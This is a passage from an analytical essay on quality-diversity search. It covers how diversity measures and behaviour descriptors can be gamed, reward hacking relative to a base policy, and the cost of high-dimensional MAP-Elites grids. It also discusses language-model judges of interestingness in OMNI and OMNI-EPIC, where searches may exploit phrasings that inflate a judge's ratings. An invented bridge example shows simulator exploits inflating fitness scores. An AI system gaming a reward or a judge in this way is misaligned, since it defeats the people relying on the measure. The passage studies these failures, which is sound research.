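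Two measures of variety can also diverge for harmless reasons. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a search for recommendations in which a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbors and decides whether it is new. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but the average distance between its entries hardly changed after about 100 evaluations. The researchers think the later entries were more likely distinct ideas within the region the archive already spanned than old ideas that the search had learned to present as new. Average distance can miss real additions. If an archive has entries at 0 and 10 on a line, the average distance is 10, and adding a new idea at 5 lowers it to 6.7. Someone would have to read the entries to find out which explanation is right.

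Comparison with a baseline makes such cases easier to judge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behavior. Hacking occurs when a proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic example, average speed and commute time are closely related in ordinary driving, but a policy optimized for average speed achieved a lower true reward than typical human drivers. The paper does not apply this test to descriptors, but one could do so by checking whether a search that uses a descriptor produces less of the wanted variety than a simple search without it.

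*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* contains a comparison of this sort. According to the language model's own ratings, its search had a significantly higher QD-score than every baseline in writing opinions and stories. The researchers then had people read samples without knowing which method had produced them. The readers' ratings gave a human version of the QD-score, which counted only the categories that they could recognize:

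| Method | Human QD-score | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Search with AI feedback | 0.772 | 3.900 |
| Same prompt every time | 0.767 | 4.133 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.533 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.300 |

When readers judged the texts, the search's lead over the simplest baseline, repeated prompting, almost disappeared but did not reverse, and the search stayed well ahead of two other baselines. By the baseline test, the search had not hacked its measure, although its advantage over repeated prompting was larger on that measure than in the readers' judgments. The readers were co-authors and selected colleagues who saw only a sample of the texts, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

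### The cost of more dimensions

A designer who worries about missing something could add more features to the descriptor. With ten bins per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give 1,000,000. Vassiliades and colleagues measured the effect in their maze by recording the robot's position at one, five or ten moments, which gives two, ten or twenty numbers. They also tested their own variant, CVT-MAP-Elites, which divides the space into 5,000 regions however many numbers the descriptor has. Each run evaluated 200,000 candidates:

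| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in the grid | Share filled, MAP-Elites | Share filled, 5,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | Too many to store | – | 36% |

The grids had fewer bins per number as the descriptor grew. The largest grid had only two bins per number, but it still had five times as many cells as the run had evaluations. A descriptor of 50 numbers would have needed 4,096 terabytes of memory just to keep track of the cells.

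Large grids also weaken selection. When most cells are empty, a new solution seldom has to compete for one, so almost any solution survives and becomes a parent. With a descriptor of six numbers, the fastest six-legged robot typically walked at 0.47 meters per second under both MAP-Elites and the version with a fixed number of regions. With 24 numbers, the speed was 0.16 for MAP-Elites and 0.44 for the other version. The 24 numbers recorded controller settings instead of foot contact, so length alone does not explain the drop from 0.47 to 0.16. The gap between 0.16 and 0.44 is a fairer measure of how much the large grid reduced speed, because both algorithms used the same descriptor.

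Using a fixed number of regions keeps the amount of computation manageable but again conflates different behaviors. If 5,000 regions have to cover every path that 500 positions can describe, each region must hold many different paths.

More features can also make gaming easier. Suppose a designer adds a feature with ten bins, and candidates can vary it freely without changing in any way the user cares about. One kind of behavior can now fill ten times as many cells, so a given number of filled cells guarantees only a tenth as many kinds. An extra feature reduces conflation only if it distinguishes kinds that the old descriptor merged.

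The additional numbers in the descriptor made little difference in the maze for the purpose Vassiliades and colleagues had in mind. The share of filled cells fell from 72 percent to half a percent, but in all 16 versions with a single open route, the best robot from the archive typically ended within 10 units of the goal (the robot's radius), whichever descriptor the search had used.

### Judges of interestingness

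The closest published statement of the thesis is in *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training agents without a fixed list of goals. *OMNI* argues that optimizing a measure of novelty, diversity or exploration often produces results that fit the measure and miss the goal. It cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and gives the example of an agent that generates many superficially different but trivial solutions. These claims match the premises that a search can satisfy a measure of difference without producing the wanted variety and that it tends to do so. *OMNI* applies them to measures of interestingness in general and does not single out the behavior descriptor or treat it as a second specification alongside the fitness function.

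Their remedy is to replace the formula with a language model. The model is trained on human writing, which contains many examples of what people find interesting, so they use it to judge which tasks an agent should learn next. They tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game in which players gather materials and make tools. The researchers mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. When the model classified a task as boring, the program cut its chance of selection to a thousandth. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practiced tasks at random or chose them only by how quickly they were improving.

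This is good evidence that a language model can recognize repetition that a simple formula misses, but weaker evidence that such a judge would resist gaming. The researchers decided beforehand which tasks were interesting and fixed the list, so no task could change in response to what the judge accepted. A search that writes its own candidates can drift toward ones that exploit the judge's errors, as happened with the labeler in ACES.

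The later system OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) does write its own tasks. One language model proposes a task and another writes the code for it, including the simulated world and the reward. The system then compares the task with the most similar ones in its archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. An agent trains on each accepted task, and the archive, which includes failed tasks, supplies examples for later proposals.

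Inspecting the archive can work well for catching false variety if the archive is small, or if something directs attention to the right place, as the supposedly impossible cell did for the elbow-walking robot. But OMNI-EPIC uses its archive before anyone has to look at it, so inspection may come too late to prevent harm. Its design suggests that if the check wrongly accepted a trivial variation, an agent would train on it and the next task could be modeled on it, though this is not an experimental finding. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a simpler version of this loop, in which stored texts go straight into the prompts for new ones.

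Its results suggest that a judge is least reliable on the texts it rates highest. People and the language model put texts in the same category 83 percent of the time, about as often as two people did. The model's quality ratings mostly matched human opinion, but the correlation dropped for texts that it rated between 0.995 and 1. A search for quality collects texts in that range, and the researchers suspect that some had phrasings that raised the model's rating without making the text better. They suggest using several, in the hope that the models make different mistakes.

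Inspecting an archive once may not be enough if the search keeps changing. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance which suits an open-ended system early on can later become ineffective, so people have to keep updating it. The paper also maintains that these systems do not optimize a fixed, explicit objective, which limits how widely the descriptor can be treated as a second specification. That view best fits a quality-diversity search with a fixed descriptor, because the designer has written down in advance what counts as different. If a language model judges novelty case by case, the nearest thing to a specification is the prompt plus whatever the model learned in training, and nobody can read that combination as they could read a formula.

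### Four combinations of fitness and descriptor

An invented example separates the effects of the two specifications. A program designs footbridges in a simulator. Its user wants strong bridges of four types: beam, arch, truss and suspension. The fitness score is the load in tonnes that a bridge can carry. The simulator is either sound or has a different fault for each type, which lets a bridge that would collapse under its own weight record an enormous load:

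| Type | Load of the best real bridge | Recorded load of the best exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 40 | 200 |
| Arch | 80 | 300 |
| Truss | 90 | 500 |
| Suspension | 100 | 900 |

The sound descriptor is the type of bridge. The flawed one is the color of the paint, which can be red, blue, green or gray for any bridge. Both give four cells. If MAP-Elites runs long enough to find the fittest possible bridge for every cell, the archives are as follows:

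| | Descriptor: type | Descriptor: color |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound fitness** | Four types of real bridge; QD-score 310 | The same real suspension bridge in four colors; QD-score 400 |
| **Flawed fitness** | Four different exploits; QD-score 1,900 | The same exploit in four colors; QD-score 3,600 |

All four archives have 100 percent coverage. The QD-score is lowest for the only archive the user wanted and highest for the one with a single useless design.

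If the fitness function is sound but the descriptor is flawed, the results are less varied. All four bridges would stand, but a user whose site could not take a suspension bridge would have no alternative. A sound descriptor does not protect against a flawed fitness function, because the search uses the same faulty score to pick the winner in every cell and so fills each cell with its own exploit.

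Whether that is good depends on who receives the archive. A tester who wants to repair the simulator learns about four faults at once from the archive sorted by type. The archive sorted by color reveals only the suspension fault, so the tester would have to fix it and run the search again to find the next one. Both archives are dangerous for a company that builds the designs without examining them. The company might trust the archive sorted by type more, since high scores from four different types could look like independent evidence that the simulator works.

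A descriptor that is sound for the builder can also be flawed for the tester. If the same simulator fault could be exploited by all four of the builder's types of bridge, the tester would get four examples of one fault.

The same dependence on the descriptor affects two safety tests that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the first, MAP-Elites must find good candidates for a list of desirable cells without ever finding a high-scoring candidate for a list of undesirable ones. In the second, novelty search must discover as many new behaviors as possible without evaluating a single robot that crashes into a wall. Both tests need a program that detects what the search must avoid. If the descriptor placed a dangerous candidate in a permitted cell, the search would pass the first test despite having found that candidate. A crash is easier to define, so the second test would be harder to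 pass by mistake, unless the simulator failed to register the collision.
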